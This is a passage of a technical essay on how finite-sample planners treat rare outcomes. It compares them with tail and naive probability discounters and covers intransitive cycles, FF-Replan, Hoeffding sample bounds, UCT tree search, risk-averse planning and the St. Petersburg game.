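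Another test uses the axiom of Independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. According to Independence, it should also prefer a lottery between X and some third prospect to a lottery between Y and that same prospect, if X and Y have equal chances. Kosonen shows that tail discounters violate this in an alarming way. Her example, with utilities in place of dollars, has two tickets:

- The safe ticket has a 0.98 chance of yielding 1 and otherwise yields nothing.
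- The risky ticket has a 0.99 chance of yielding 1 and a 0.01 chance of losing 1,000,000.

The tickets differ only in the remaining 2% of cases, where the safe ticket yields nothing and the risky one is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1,000,000. A tail discounter would reject that even bet on its own. But with a threshold of 0.01, it prefers the risky ticket because it ignores the 1% chance of a loss, however large the loss is.

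With 40 samples, the planner's matching threshold is about 0.017, and a tail discounter with that threshold also takes the risky ticket. If the planner uses fresh draws for each ticket, it typically makes the same choice, but only in 52% of runs. It picks the risky ticket outright in 37% of runs and the safe one in 33%, and flips a coin in the rest. If it were offered the even bet alone, it would miss the loss about once in a trillion runs, so its typical choices also violate Independence. If it samples shared states instead, it typically picks the safe ticket, in 55% of runs. The state in which the risky ticket loses and the state in which it does better are equally probable, but the loss decides the choice whenever both are in the sample.

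### Preferring what is more often higher

The planner can be described more directly as preferring the option whose n-sample average is more often higher. This is correct almost by definition for a choice between two options, if the planner breaks ties by flipping a coin. It remains open whether these pairwise preferences form a ranking.

When n is 1, this is what psychologists call the most probable winner model, in which the agent picks whichever option is more likely to give the better outcome. In his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson objects to a similar practice, judging gambles by the probability of a gain alone. He argues that each outcome's utility must be weighted by its probability. The planner does use the sizes of utilities within a sample, but with a single draw only their order matters.

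The rule can lead in a circle. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three options:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Option B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Option C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A planner that draws one state and scores both options in it prefers A to B in states 1 and 2, B to C in states 1 and 3, and C to A in states 2 and 3. Each preference holds in two-thirds of runs, so the planner's typical choices form a cycle. If all three options are available, each is best in a third of runs, so there is no typical choice.

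Each option gives an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3, so an expected-utility maximiser or a tail discounter would be indifferent between them. But the planner would pay to move around the circle. If it holds A, it typically accepts C for a fee of 0.5, because it still gains 0.5 in states 2 and 3. It then typically swaps C for B and B for A, paying 0.5 each time. A trader who repeats each offer until the planner accepts will eventually return it to A and collect 1.5 in fees.

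Drawing more shared states doesn't necessarily break the cycle. With two draws the cycle reverses, and B beats A in five-ninths of runs. The gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and A have the same distribution, so A beats B as often as B beats C and C beats A. If either A or B beats the other more often, the three comparisons therefore form a cycle.

This particular cycle disappears with fresh draws for each option, because the three options are then identical lotteries, but other cycles remain. *Maximally Nontransitive Dice* (Buhler, Graham and Hales, 2018) discusses three dice with equally likely faces, (2, 6, 7), (1, 5, 9) and (3, 4, 8). Each die has a mean of 5. In single rolls, the first die beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. If players compare the totals of two rolls, every result reverses. From nine rolls on, the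 pattern no longer changes, and the first die beats both others.

Buhler and colleagues also prove that, for any number of options, there is a set of dice that produces every possible arrangement of pairwise wins and losses at infinitely many values of n, so the pattern need not stabilize as n grows. *Schuttes property for sets of tournaments and an application to dice games* (2026) restates this result and notes that a player may need quite a few rolls to get a particular arrangement. The dice in the proof all have the same mean. If two options have different means, the one with the higher mean wins more often once n is large enough.

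Simple options can produce cycles in single rolls. Angel and Davis show in *A Direct Construction of Non-Transitive Dice Sets* (2016) that k dice with at most k + 1 sides each can produce any arrangement of wins. The preferences can also be fairly strong. According to *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026), three dice can form a cycle with any rational winning probability between 1/2 and about 0.618, while the shared-state cycle above reaches 2/3.

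Researchers agree less about whether people's choices form cycles. Butler and Pogrebna tested 11 sets of three gambles on 100 participants and found some apparent cycles of the kind the most probable winner model predicts. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues that their tests can't properly distinguish transitive from intransitive models if people's preferences vary.

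The planner's preferences can also be intransitive when the options differ enormously in expected utility, as the devil's tickets from the previous section show. Suppose again that utility is proportional to years, that each ticket works only in states where the previous one would have worked, and that the planner compares tickets on 100 shared states. If the old ticket works in any sampled state, the new one almost certainly does too, and it gives ten times as many years. If the old ticket works in none, both score zero and the planner flips a coin. It is therefore more likely than not to accept any given swap, even the 50,000th. But if it compares the original one-year ticket with any ticket after the 4,972nd swap, it typically keeps the sure year, because the chance of winning is then below 0.0069.

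A tail discounter with the same threshold would refuse the 4,973rd swap. The planner instead behaves like a state discounter who compares options in pairs, which puts it in the intransitive branch of Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma. Fresh draws don't remove the intransitivity. The planner then tends to swap until the chance of winning is about 1 in 100,000, after some 11,500 swaps, but it typically prefers the sure year to the ticket it has reached.

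### Dominance under the two ways of sampling

A planner that evaluates its options on the same n sampled states can never rank a statewise dominated option above the one that dominates it. If X is at least as good as Y in every state, it is at least as good in each sampled state, so X's average can't be lower than Y's.

But the sample may contain none of the states in which X is better, and then the planner sees a tie. Suppose it can choose between a free ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000,000 and nothing. With 100 samples, it sees a tie in 90.5% of runs. If it breaks ties by flipping a coin, it turns down the free ticket in about 45% of runs. A tail discounter would break the tie by ordinary expected utility, but the planner samples because expected utility is too hard to compute. It could draw more samples after a tie or, if the options are simple enough, check for dominance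 before it starts.

With fresh draws, the planner can rank the worse option strictly higher, as it did in about 8.7% of runs with the improved gamble in the first section. With a small budget, it barely separates a dominated option from a better one. Kosonen's options X and Y, for example, differ only in one state of probability 0.01, where Y is better. With one fresh draw for each, the planner ranks X higher in 25.5% of runs and Y higher in 26.0%, and ties them in the rest. With one shared draw, it never ranks X higher, but it ties them in 99% of runs.

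Over many runs, the fresh-draw planner does at least favour the better option, even when "better" is defined by the broader principle of stochastic dominance. X stochastically dominates Y if X is at least as likely as Y to reach any given level of utility, and more likely to reach at least one level. The average of n draws from X then also stochastically dominates the average of n draws from Y. If the two sets of draws are independent, X's average is higher more often than Y's.

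Shared-state sampling can fail this test. Suppose option A in the three-state example pays 0.1 more in every state, and so yields 3.1, 2.1 or 1.1. It now stochastically dominates option C, which yields 1, 3 or 2, so both an expected-utility maximiser and a tail discounter would prefer A. But with one shared draw, the planner still picks C in two-thirds of runs, because C pays more in states 2 and 3. Kosonen finds that state discounters who compare options in pairs can also violate stochastic dominance. Their choices, like the shared-state planner's, depend on which payoffs the options give in the same state, whereas a tail discounter considers only each option's own distribution.

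## Does it matter how finely outcomes are divided?

A naive discounter ignores a prize that comes in two slightly different versions if the probability of each version is below the threshold, even when a finite-sample planner would usually see one of them. An agent can describe almost any outcome in more detail, and each added detail divides it into several less probable ones. With enough detail, the probability of every outcome falls below any threshold above zero. Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem and asks whether a privileged way of dividing outcomes avoids it.

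One of her examples is human extinction. An agent could treat an asteroid impact at some time in the next 100 years as a single outcome, or it could separate an impact between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 from one an hour later. Dividing time this way can also bring the probability of each outcome below the threshold when the total risk is much larger. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably permanent) within a century. Spread evenly over the century's roughly 877,000 hours, that is about 1 in 5.3 million per hour, which is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Monton's threshold is much lower, but dividing the century into microseconds would bring each outcome's probability below it too.

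### Repairs

The most obvious repair is to count two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Someone indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple would treat them as one outcome and add their probabilities. The philosopher John Broome proposes a similar principle, which separates two outcomes only when some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other.

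This handles differences that nobody cares about, but many differences matter slightly. Extinction on 16 February is not exactly as bad as extinction on 15 February, so the agent still has to count them separately. Kosonen points out that it could then ignore every possible date of extinction even if extinction were very likely, which she calls absurd. The agent could group outcomes of roughly equal value, but the width of the groups would then determine what it ignores, and there is no obvious right width.

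Another suggestion is to lower the threshold until at least one outcome is above it. This fails if every outcome has a probability of zero, as when an ideally sharp dart lands on a board where each point has a different utility. It also fails in a more ordinary case, where one dull outcome, such as nothing happening, is already above the threshold. The agent then has no reason to lower the threshold and goes on ignoring every other outcome.

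State discounters face the same problem with how states are divided. A donor who wants to know whether her gift could prevent a catastrophe might distinguish three states, in which the catastrophe happens whatever she does, happens unless she gives, or doesn't happen at all. This division is convenient, but catastrophes vary in severity, so dividing the states by their payoffs would produce many more than three.

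Tail discounting avoids the problem. Dividing an outcome doesn't change how good its parts are compared with everything else, so together they occupy the same part of the ranking, and the agent still removes the same total probability from each end. This also works for the dart, because the agent can drop the best and worst regions of the board even though each point has probability zero.

### Why random draws don't depend on the division

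A finite-sample planner avoids it too. Suppose someone divides an outcome of probability p into m parts with the same utility as the original and with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ that add up to p. A draw lands on one of the parts with probability p₁ + … + pₘ = p, so the division doesn't change a draw's chance of producing each level of utility. Since the draws are independent, the distribution of their average doesn't change, and the planner makes each choice with the same probability as before.

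For example, suppose the planner can choose between a sure utility of 1 and a 1% chance of 10,000. The winning event can be divided into 1,000 equally likely parts, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A naive discounter with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 scores the undivided gamble at 100 and takes it. If it counts the parts as separate outcomes, it drops all 1,000, scores the gamble at 0 and takes the sure 1. A tail discounter with the same threshold scores the gamble at about 99 in both cases.

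A planner with 1,000 samples gets at least one hit with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, however many parts there are. Its chance of drawing a given part is only about 1%, but any part counts as a hit. It gets ten hits on average, and if it gets exactly ten, the chance that they all land on different parts is 96%. Each hit contributes 10,000 to the total.

The parts don't need to have exactly the same utility. If each part's utility differs from the original outcome's by at most d, the average for any given set of draws changes by at most d, so tiny differences have only tiny effects on the planner's valuation. But if a naive discounter divides outcomes by preference, differences of a billionth of a unit can split an outcome it would have counted into 1,000 outcomes that it ignores.

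This argument covers a single choice with no further decisions after it. A planner that must also decide how to respond to each possible observation can still be affected by how finely outcomes are divided. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of a fault, and a faulty machine displays one of 1,000 codes that all mean the same thing. Two repairs are available, and each works half the time, independently of the other. With 1,000 samples, the planner sees about ten faults, nearly all with different codes. If it plans a separate response to each code, it usually has only one simulated future per code and can pick whichever repair works in that future. At least one repair works in 75% of cases, so the planner estimates that it will fix 75% of faults. If it pooled ten faults and chose one repair for all of them, it would estimate about 59%. The true figure is 50%. Dividing the fault into many codes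 makes it look easier to fix, even though the fault still appears in the samples. This is a form of the overfitting that the DESPOT paper reports when there are many possible observations.

### Planners that list outcomes and drop some

Some planners start from a list of each action's possible results and their probabilities instead of drawing outcomes at random. They shorten the list to make the problem easier, for example by dropping every result below a probability cut-off or keeping only the k most likely results.

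The extreme case is single-outcome determinisation, which keeps one result per action and treats it as certain. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that used this method to win the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. It kept the most likely result of each action and solved the simplified problem with FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. It then followed the resulting plan, and if an action had an unexpected result, it made a new plan from there.

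Such planners judge each listed outcome by its own probability, so their choices depend on how the list divides outcomes. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.6. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome will assume failure. If the list instead splits failure into three kinds with probability 0.2 each, the planner will assume success, though the action is no more likely to work.

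When k is above 1, dividing one result can also make the planner drop another. Suppose a planner keeps the two most likely results of each action, and a robot's step succeeds with probability 0.7, slips with probability 0.2 and breaks something with probability 0.1. The planner keeps success and slipping. But if the list divides success into landing slightly to the left and landing slightly to the right, at 0.35 each, the planner keeps those two and drops slipping.

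Looking further ahead also divides outcomes more finely. If a planner applies its cut-off to whole histories, each extra step splits every history into less probable ones. After 20 flips of a fair coin, every possible sequence has a probability below one in a million, so a planner with that cut-off would drop them all. If the planner applies the cut-off to each step separately, it always has something left, but dropping a 5% branch at each of 20 steps leaves out 64% of the total probability.

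Yoon and colleagues also tested all-outcomes determinisation, which turns every possible result of an action into a separate action that the planner can choose. This keeps rare results but discards their probabilities, so the planner may rely on a lucky result as if it could make that result happen.

### Where these planners failed

In the 2004 competition, planners had up to 30 attempts at each problem. The version of FF-Replan that kept only each action's most likely result succeeded in all 30 attempts on 12 of the 14 block-stacking and delivery problems. In these problems, an action could go wrong without doing lasting damage, so the planner could recover by making a new plan.

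The planner did much worse on problems where a mistake could be permanent. In one problem, putting down a block could set off an explosion that destroyed the table or another block. The planner succeeded in only 3 of 30 attempts because it planned as if explosions could not happen. The all-outcomes version succeeded in 5, and every other planner failed every time, including those that reasoned about probabilities. In a driving problem with a risk of flat tires, each version reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while one competitor reached it in all 30.

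Dropping rare results can also hide the only route to success. In a travel problem, each action had a very small chance of working, so the right approach was to keep trying. The most-likely-result version never reached the goal, because in its simplified model trying again never worked. The all-outcomes version reached the goal in all 30 attempts.

FF-Replan wasn't entered in the 2006 competition, but "FF-Replan: A Baseline for Probabilistic Planning" reports that the all-outcomes version did better than the winner in its own tests on the same problems. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the competition, since most of the problems didn't test how well a planner handles chance.

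Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, measured more directly how much dropping results worsens a plan. In their racetrack problem, a car tries to finish in as few moves as possible, but it sometimes slips or accelerates in the wrong direction. For each type of action, they looked for the best one or two results to keep and rescaled the probabilities of those results to add up to 1, as a naive discounter does. The table shows how much longer the car took, on average, than with an optimal plan.

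| Track | Best single result | Best two results | All-outcomes determinisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9% | 5% | 127% |
| Medium | 28% | 7% | 119% |
| Large | 49% | 12% | 103% |

The all-outcomes planner did worst because it could decide never to accelerate and rely on the car's rare errors to reach the finish.

In another of their tests, a car crosses a triangular road network where only some places have a spare tire. Using a model in which tires never go flat, the planner reached the goal in 30, 10 and 4 of 50 attempts on the three smallest maps, and never on the other seven. Using a model in which every move ends with a flat tire, it succeeded in all 50 attempts on nine maps, and in 28 on the largest, where it ran out of time. But Pineda and Zilberstein warn that always keeping the worst result would work badly on the racetrack. They found no simple rule for choosing which result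 to keep.

### Limiting the total that is ignored

These failures are mostly in the past, and researchers began fixing them soon after the first competitions. One approach was to limit the total probability that a planner ignores. Pineda and Zilberstein describe RFF, a 2010 planner that keeps extending its plan to cover more situations until the chance of ending up outside the plan is below a set threshold. Dividing an event into tiny parts can't make RFF miss it entirely unless the event's total probability is already below the threshold.

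Their own planner marks some results as exceptions and plans for up to k of them in one run, using each exception's true probability. Once k exceptions have occurred, it makes a new plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of an exception. A plan that ignores exceptions covers what happens 36% of the time, while allowing one exception raises this to 74% and allowing three raises it to 98%. Dividing an exception into several kinds makes no difference as long as the planner marks them all as exceptions. On three further racetrack problems, a planner that kept one normal result per action and allowed one exception came within 4% of the optimal cost, using less than 2% of the computing time that full planning took. With no exceptions allowed, the cost was at least 19% above optimal.

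Yoon and colleagues returned to random draws. Their method samples many possible futures, finds a plan for each as if that future were certain, and takes the first action that comes up most often. How finely the outcomes are divided doesn't affect this method, but choosing by vote causes a different problem. If a disaster occurs in 1% of the sampled futures, it can change only about 1% of the votes, however terrible it is and however many futures are sampled. Averaging the results instead would let a single terrible future outweigh many slightly better ones, but the estimates would still be too optimistic because each plan is made with knowledge of what will happen.

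They also tried a method that simulates each possible first action several times, lets FF-Replan choose the later actions, and averages the lengths of the resulting plans. A prototype did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on the 2006 version of the exploding-blocks problem. Robust Sparse Sampling, the 2025 planner from the first section, also samples outcomes from a simulator, so it has no list of outcomes to shorten.

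Planners that drop individual branches below a cut-off and rescale the rest are therefore naive discounters in practice. Planners that keep the k most likely results are similar, but their threshold changes from one action to the next. Like a tail discounter, RFF limits the total probability it ignores, but it doesn't choose which outcomes to ignore by how good or bad they are, so it can miss ordinary outcomes as well as extreme ones. A finite-sample planner that averages its draws resembles a tail discounter more closely than RFF does, because the planner and the tail discounter both depend only on how probable each level of utility is, however the outcomes are labelled.

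## How many samples make the planner an expected-utility maximiser?

Drawing more samples brings a finite-sample planner's choices closer to those of an expected-utility maximiser. In the running example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000,000, a planner with a million samples draws the prize about 1,000 times, and each of those draws adds 1 to its average. Its valuation falls between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of runs and is too high about as often as too low, so "expected utility with noise" describes this planner accurately. The number of samples needed depends mainly on how far apart the best and worst outcomes are.

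### The Hoeffding requirement

In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits how often an average of independent draws can be far from its expected value. If every draw lies in an interval of width R, the chance that the average of n draws is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²/R²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, the planner needs 2nε²/R² to be at least ln(2/δ), which means

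n ≥ R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

| Range of utilities R | Tolerated error ε | Chance of exceeding it δ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 in a million | 2,902 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 73,778 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 7 × 10^14 |

Increasing confidence or adding options requires relatively few extra samples, because δ and the number of options appear only inside a logarithm. With the figures in the first row, the planner needs 1,659 samples of each option to estimate 100 options at once. Range and precision have a larger effect, since doubling R or halving ε quadruples the number of samples.

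A planner that meets the requirement still misses rare outcomes, but the ones it usually misses have little effect on expected utility. With 738 samples, it misses an event in more than half of runs only if the event's probability is below about 0.00094. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, such an event changes an option's expected utility by at most 0.00094, far less than the tolerated 0.05. A tail discounter with the matching threshold would lose almost as little, so with utilities in this range it hardly matters which of the two rules the planner resembles.

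The formula often gives far more samples than the choice requires, because it has to hold for every distribution within the interval. In the running example, the planner chooses correctly as long as its error is below 999. With R = 1,000,000, ε = 999 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.85 million samples, although 3,000 are enough for a 95% chance of a hit and therefore of the right choice. Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance of the outcomes into account, lowers the figure to about 9,600. But the planner would have to know the variance, and it would estimate it as zero from a sample with no hits.

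The tolerated error could also grow with the range. If ε is always 5% of R, then 738 samples are enough whether R is 1 or a million. But when R = 1,000,000, the tolerated error is 50,000. In the running example, the planner would take the sure 1 in 48% of runs and lose 999 in expected utility each time, which is within the tolerated error.

### Why no budget is enough for every gamble

If utility is unbounded, R is infinite and the formula gives no answer. No other formula would help, because no finite budget is enough for every gamble. For any budget of n samples, a gamble can have a 0.05/n chance of winning, so the planner samples a win in fewer than 5% of runs. In the rest, it chooses a sure utility of 1 over the gamble, however large the prize. With a budget of a trillion samples, the gamble could be a 1 in 20 trillion chance of a utility of 20 quadrillion, which has an expected utility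 of 1,000.

For any single gamble with a finite expected utility, some finite sample budget is enough, but it is hard to know how large it must be. A simulator returns outcomes one at a time and doesn't reveal the largest possible one. After n draws without a payoff, the planner can't distinguish a gamble that never pays from one that pays an enormous sum with a probability well below 1/n. It can work out a sufficient budget only if it has R from another source, such as the rules of a game or a utility function with known upper and lower bounds.

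### Planning several steps ahead

Computer scientists usually model problems with several steps as Markov decision processes, in which each action yields a reward and leads at random to a new state, where the agent chooses again. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) extends the sampling idea to such problems. From the current state, the planner simulates each of the k available actions C times. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps, where it gives each state a value of zero. It then computes values back up the tree. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states, and a state's value is the value of its best action. The planner then takes the action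 with the highest value in the current state.

For any tolerance ε, Kearns and colleagues give a C and an H that bring the agent's expected total reward within ε of the best possible from every state. Neither number depends on how many states there are. The planner needs only the average value of the next states, and Hoeffding-style reasoning applies to that average even though a small sample may give a very poor picture of where an action leads. This reasoning requires bounded values, so the proof assumes a largest possible reward, and C grows with its square.

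The guarantee requires a tree of size about (kC)^H. Even an easy-looking problem with two actions, γ = 0.5, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1 gives H = 9 and C of about 27 million, which means more than 10^69 simulated steps. Raising the largest reward to 10 multiplies C by over 100 and the size of the tree by over 10^18, even before counting the extra depth that larger rewards require. These are worst-case figures, and a much smaller tree may do well in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

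Some exponential growth in the number of simulator calls is unavoidable. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth H in which every action has a deterministic result and a single leaf, chosen at random, holds the only reward. Any planner that has only a simulator must make on the order of 2^H calls to find that leaf. With 30 steps there are over a billion leaves. The reward is rare among the plans the planner could try, but unlike a lottery prize, it is certain for an agent that knows the route.

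According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if a planner can sample every action in every state, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon, but in proportion to the number of states. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) replaces the separate subtrees with layers of next states that all the branches share, which makes it practical for the planner to use many more samples.

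A tree also changes the chance of finding a rare outcome. Suppose a prize requires two consecutive events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and the planner draws 100 next states at each point. For a fixed pair of actions, its tree has 10,000 endings. If these were independent, the planner would find the prize in 63% of runs. It finds the prize in only 47%, because the endings share just 100 first steps, and in 37% of runs none of those steps contains the first event.

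Kearns and colleagues also suggest drawing fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting reduces the effect of errors. Their scheme multiplies the number of samples by γ² at each step. With γ = 0.9, a state ten steps ahead gets about an eighth as many samples per action as the current one, so an event there must have about eight times the probability to appear in the samples equally often.

### How tree search spends its samples

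Sparse sampling gives every action the same number of samples, even those that look hopeless. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, gives more samples to promising actions. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) describes four phases that the search repeats. The search follows the existing tree to a point it has not fully explored, adds a new branch, simulates the rest of the history with a simple rule for choosing actions, and uses the result to update the averages along the path.

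If a planner can ignore half of the actions at each of 20 steps, its work shrinks by a factor of about a million. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT, the best-known rule for deciding which actions to ignore, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. At each point in the tree, the planner picks the action whose average so far plus a bonus is highest. In the basic version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / s), where t is the number of visits to that point and s is the number of times the planner has tried the action there. The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality for rewards between 0 and 1. The planner retries an action with a poor average only when the action's bonus has grown enough to make up the difference. It never drops the action completely, but the number of tries grows only with the logarithm of the total.

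This is a serious problem if the action looks poor because its prize is rare. Suppose the planner makes a single choice between a sure 0.5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000. The gamble has an expected utility of 1, but its average is 0 until the first hit. The table compares UCT, an even split, and a larger bonus from later work, t^(1/4)/√s.

| Total simulations | Tries of the gamble under UCT | Tries with the larger bonus | Tries with an even split |
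|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 62 (6% chance of a hit) | 276 (24%) | 5,000 (99%) |
| 1,000,000 | 108 (10%) | 3,538 (97%) | 500,000 (nearly 100%) |

Under UCT, a hundredfold increase in computing raises the chance of a hit from 6% to 10%, and a 50% chance would take about 4 × 10^37 simulations. The n in the threshold of 0.69/n is therefore the number of times the planner tries the neglected action, which can be a tiny fraction of the total.

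A rare disaster in an attractive option is much easier to find than a rare prize. Suppose the alternative to the sure 0.5 is an action that pays 1 except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000. Until the disaster appears, this action has the better average and gets over 9,900 of 10,000 simulations, so the planner almost always finds the disaster. The planner keeps sampling actions it overestimates, which corrects the error, but it rarely samples actions it underestimates. A tail discounter uses the same probability threshold for both tails, but UCT's effective threshold in these two examples is about 1 in 90 for the prize and 1 in 14,000 for the disaster.

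The bonus is designed for utilities between 0 and 1, and the prize in this example is outside that range. A designer who knew about the prize could divide all the utilities by 1,000. The bonuses would then be far larger than the difference between the averages, so the planner would try the gamble about 4,960 times out of 10,000. It would find the prize in 99% of runs, but it would no longer be selective. UCT saves work by relying on a small range, which is also why it misses the prize without rescaling.

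Kocsis and Szepesvári's original proof that UCT's estimates converge on the true values is also incomplete, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The planner's earlier results affect which futures it samples, so the draws higher up the tree aren't independent. The paper repairs the proof with the larger bonus in the table and shows that the error at the top of the tree then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from an error inherited from the values assigned at the bottom. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends this kind of result to actions with random effects and explains how to calculate a sufficient n. The calculation requires an estimate of the gap between the best action and the runner-up, which is hard to get if the gap depends on an outcome the planner hasn't yet sampled.

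In deep trees the delay can be extremely long even without chance events. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a chain of 25 decisions to stop or continue. Stopping at once pays 0.96, and each later stop pays 0.04 less, down to 0 at the last one. Continuing to the end pays 1. Every step toward the best outcome therefore looks worse than stopping earlier. A version of UCT with the larger bonus needs at least 2^1024 simulations to reach the end for the first time, while a search that checked every branch would need about 2^25, or 34 million. The selection rule in AlphaGo and its successors has the same weakness if the program starts with no preference between the two actions.

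The agent in this chain loses only 0.04 by stopping immediately. But the proof uses only the rewards the planner observes before it reaches the end, so the same bound would apply if the final reward were a million.

### Planning for the worst outcomes

Several planners from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid bad outcomes instead of maximising an average. Many use conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that tree search usually stores only a mean for each action, which can't distinguish a sure 5 from an even chance of 10 or 0. Its planners store an approximate distribution of the sampled results instead.

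Focusing on the worst outcomes doesn't make a rare disaster more likely to appear in the sample. With 100 samples, the worst 1% is a single draw, and the planner still usually misses a 1 in 1,000 disaster. A tail estimate also needs more samples than an average does, because it uses only a fraction of them. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) gives a single-step error bound that grows with the range of values and with 1/√(αn), where α is the fraction in the tail and n is the number of samples. For a range of 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 820,000 samples when α is 0.01, 100 times as many as the same formula requires for the ordinary mean. Over several steps the bound gets looser still, because it divides by α again at each step.

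In Pariente and Indelman's tests, the risk-averse planners reduced the tail cost by 17% to 51% compared with ordinary versions. They measured that cost with α = 0.1 and five sampled futures per step, so each tail estimate was the worst of five draws. Five draws contain a 1 in 100 event only 4.9% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about rare disasters.

The range matters even more for the planner in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026), which weights bad outcomes exponentially. The convergence bound for a single decision contains the factor exp(2βR), where β is the degree of risk aversion and costs lie between −R and R. If βR is 1, the factor is about 7. If it is 10, the factor is nearly 500 million, and offsetting it takes over 10^17 times as many samples because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of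 samples. This is an upper bound, so the planner may need fewer. Other planners deliberately simulate critical events more often than they occur, so they need fewer samples to find them.

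## What value does a finite-sample planner put on the St. Petersburg game?

In the St. Petersburg game, the prize is worth 2^k if a fair coin first lands heads on flip k. The prize is therefore worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds 2^k × 2^−k = 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. Yet every play ends with a finite prize, which is worth 4 or less in three plays out of four.

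The prizes here are amounts of utility. With prizes in money, Cramér got a finite value of about 2.9 by assuming that the value of money grows with its square root. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, raising the prizes enough to offset this diminishing value makes the expectation infinite again.

A finite-sample planner always puts a finite value on the game because it averages a finite number of finite prizes. That value depends on how many samples it draws.

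### One more unit for every doubling of the budget

Suppose the planner draws n samples, where n is a power of 2. The prizes with probability at least 1/n are those with k up to log2 n. Each adds 1 to the expected utility, so together they add log2 n. The planner's samples usually include these prizes in roughly the right proportions and leave out most of the others.

William Feller proved in 1945 that if S is the total payoff from n plays, then S/(n log2 n) tends to 1 in probability. This means that the chance of the ratio differing from 1 by more than any fixed margin shrinks to zero as n grows. When n is large, the average payoff S/n is therefore likely to be close to log2 n, so the planner values the game at around 10 with a thousand samples, 20 with a million and 30 with a billion.

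These figures are a little low. Prizes with a probability below 1/n have a combined probability of 1/n, so the planner draws an average of one of them per run. It draws at least one in about 63% of runs, and even the smallest raises the sample average by 2. The median valuation is about 2.6 above log2 n.

| Sample budget n | log2 n | Median valuation | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | about 12.5 | 10.3 to 17 |
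| 1 million | 19.9 | about 22.5 | 20.3 to 27 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | about 32.5 | 30.2 to 37 |

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's remark that few people would pay even $25 to play. A planner that valued dollar prizes at face value would typically need about 5.5 million samples before it would pay that much.

### Why the averages keep jumping

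The average doesn't become more stable with a larger sample, as it would for an ordinary gamble. The last column of the table shows that the middle half of runs covers a range of about 7 at every budget.

In 1985, Anders Martin-Löf showed that the difference between the average and log2 n settles into a fixed probability distribution as n runs through the powers of 2, instead of shrinking to zero. Feller's ratio of the average to log2 n still tends to 1, because log2 n keeps growing while the spread of the difference stays the same. But it does so slowly, and with a billion samples the median average is still 9% above log2 n.

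As n goes from one power of 2 to the next, the distribution changes shape slightly and then returns to where it began. *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Berkes, 2016) describes this as a roughly circular path. The distribution therefore has no single limit as n grows, although every distribution on the path has a similar spread.

The spread comes from the largest prizes. One play pays at least 32n with probability about 1/(16n), so a prize that large appears in about 6% of runs of n plays, whatever n is, and adds at least 32 to the average. With a larger budget, each prize is divided by a larger n, but larger prizes also become more likely to appear, and the two effects cancel.

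Buffon took a finite sample by hand in the eighteenth century, when he had a child play the game 2,048 times. His prizes started at 1 instead of 2, so his average of 4.9 corresponds to 9.8 here, compared with a log2 n of 11. Only about one such experiment in 13 would give a lower average. Mattalia simulated the game on a computer in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution* (2024). On the scale used here, the average was 18.6 for 10,000 plays, 14.6 for 20,000, 23.1 for 500,000 and 22.3 for a million.

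### When the prizes quadruple

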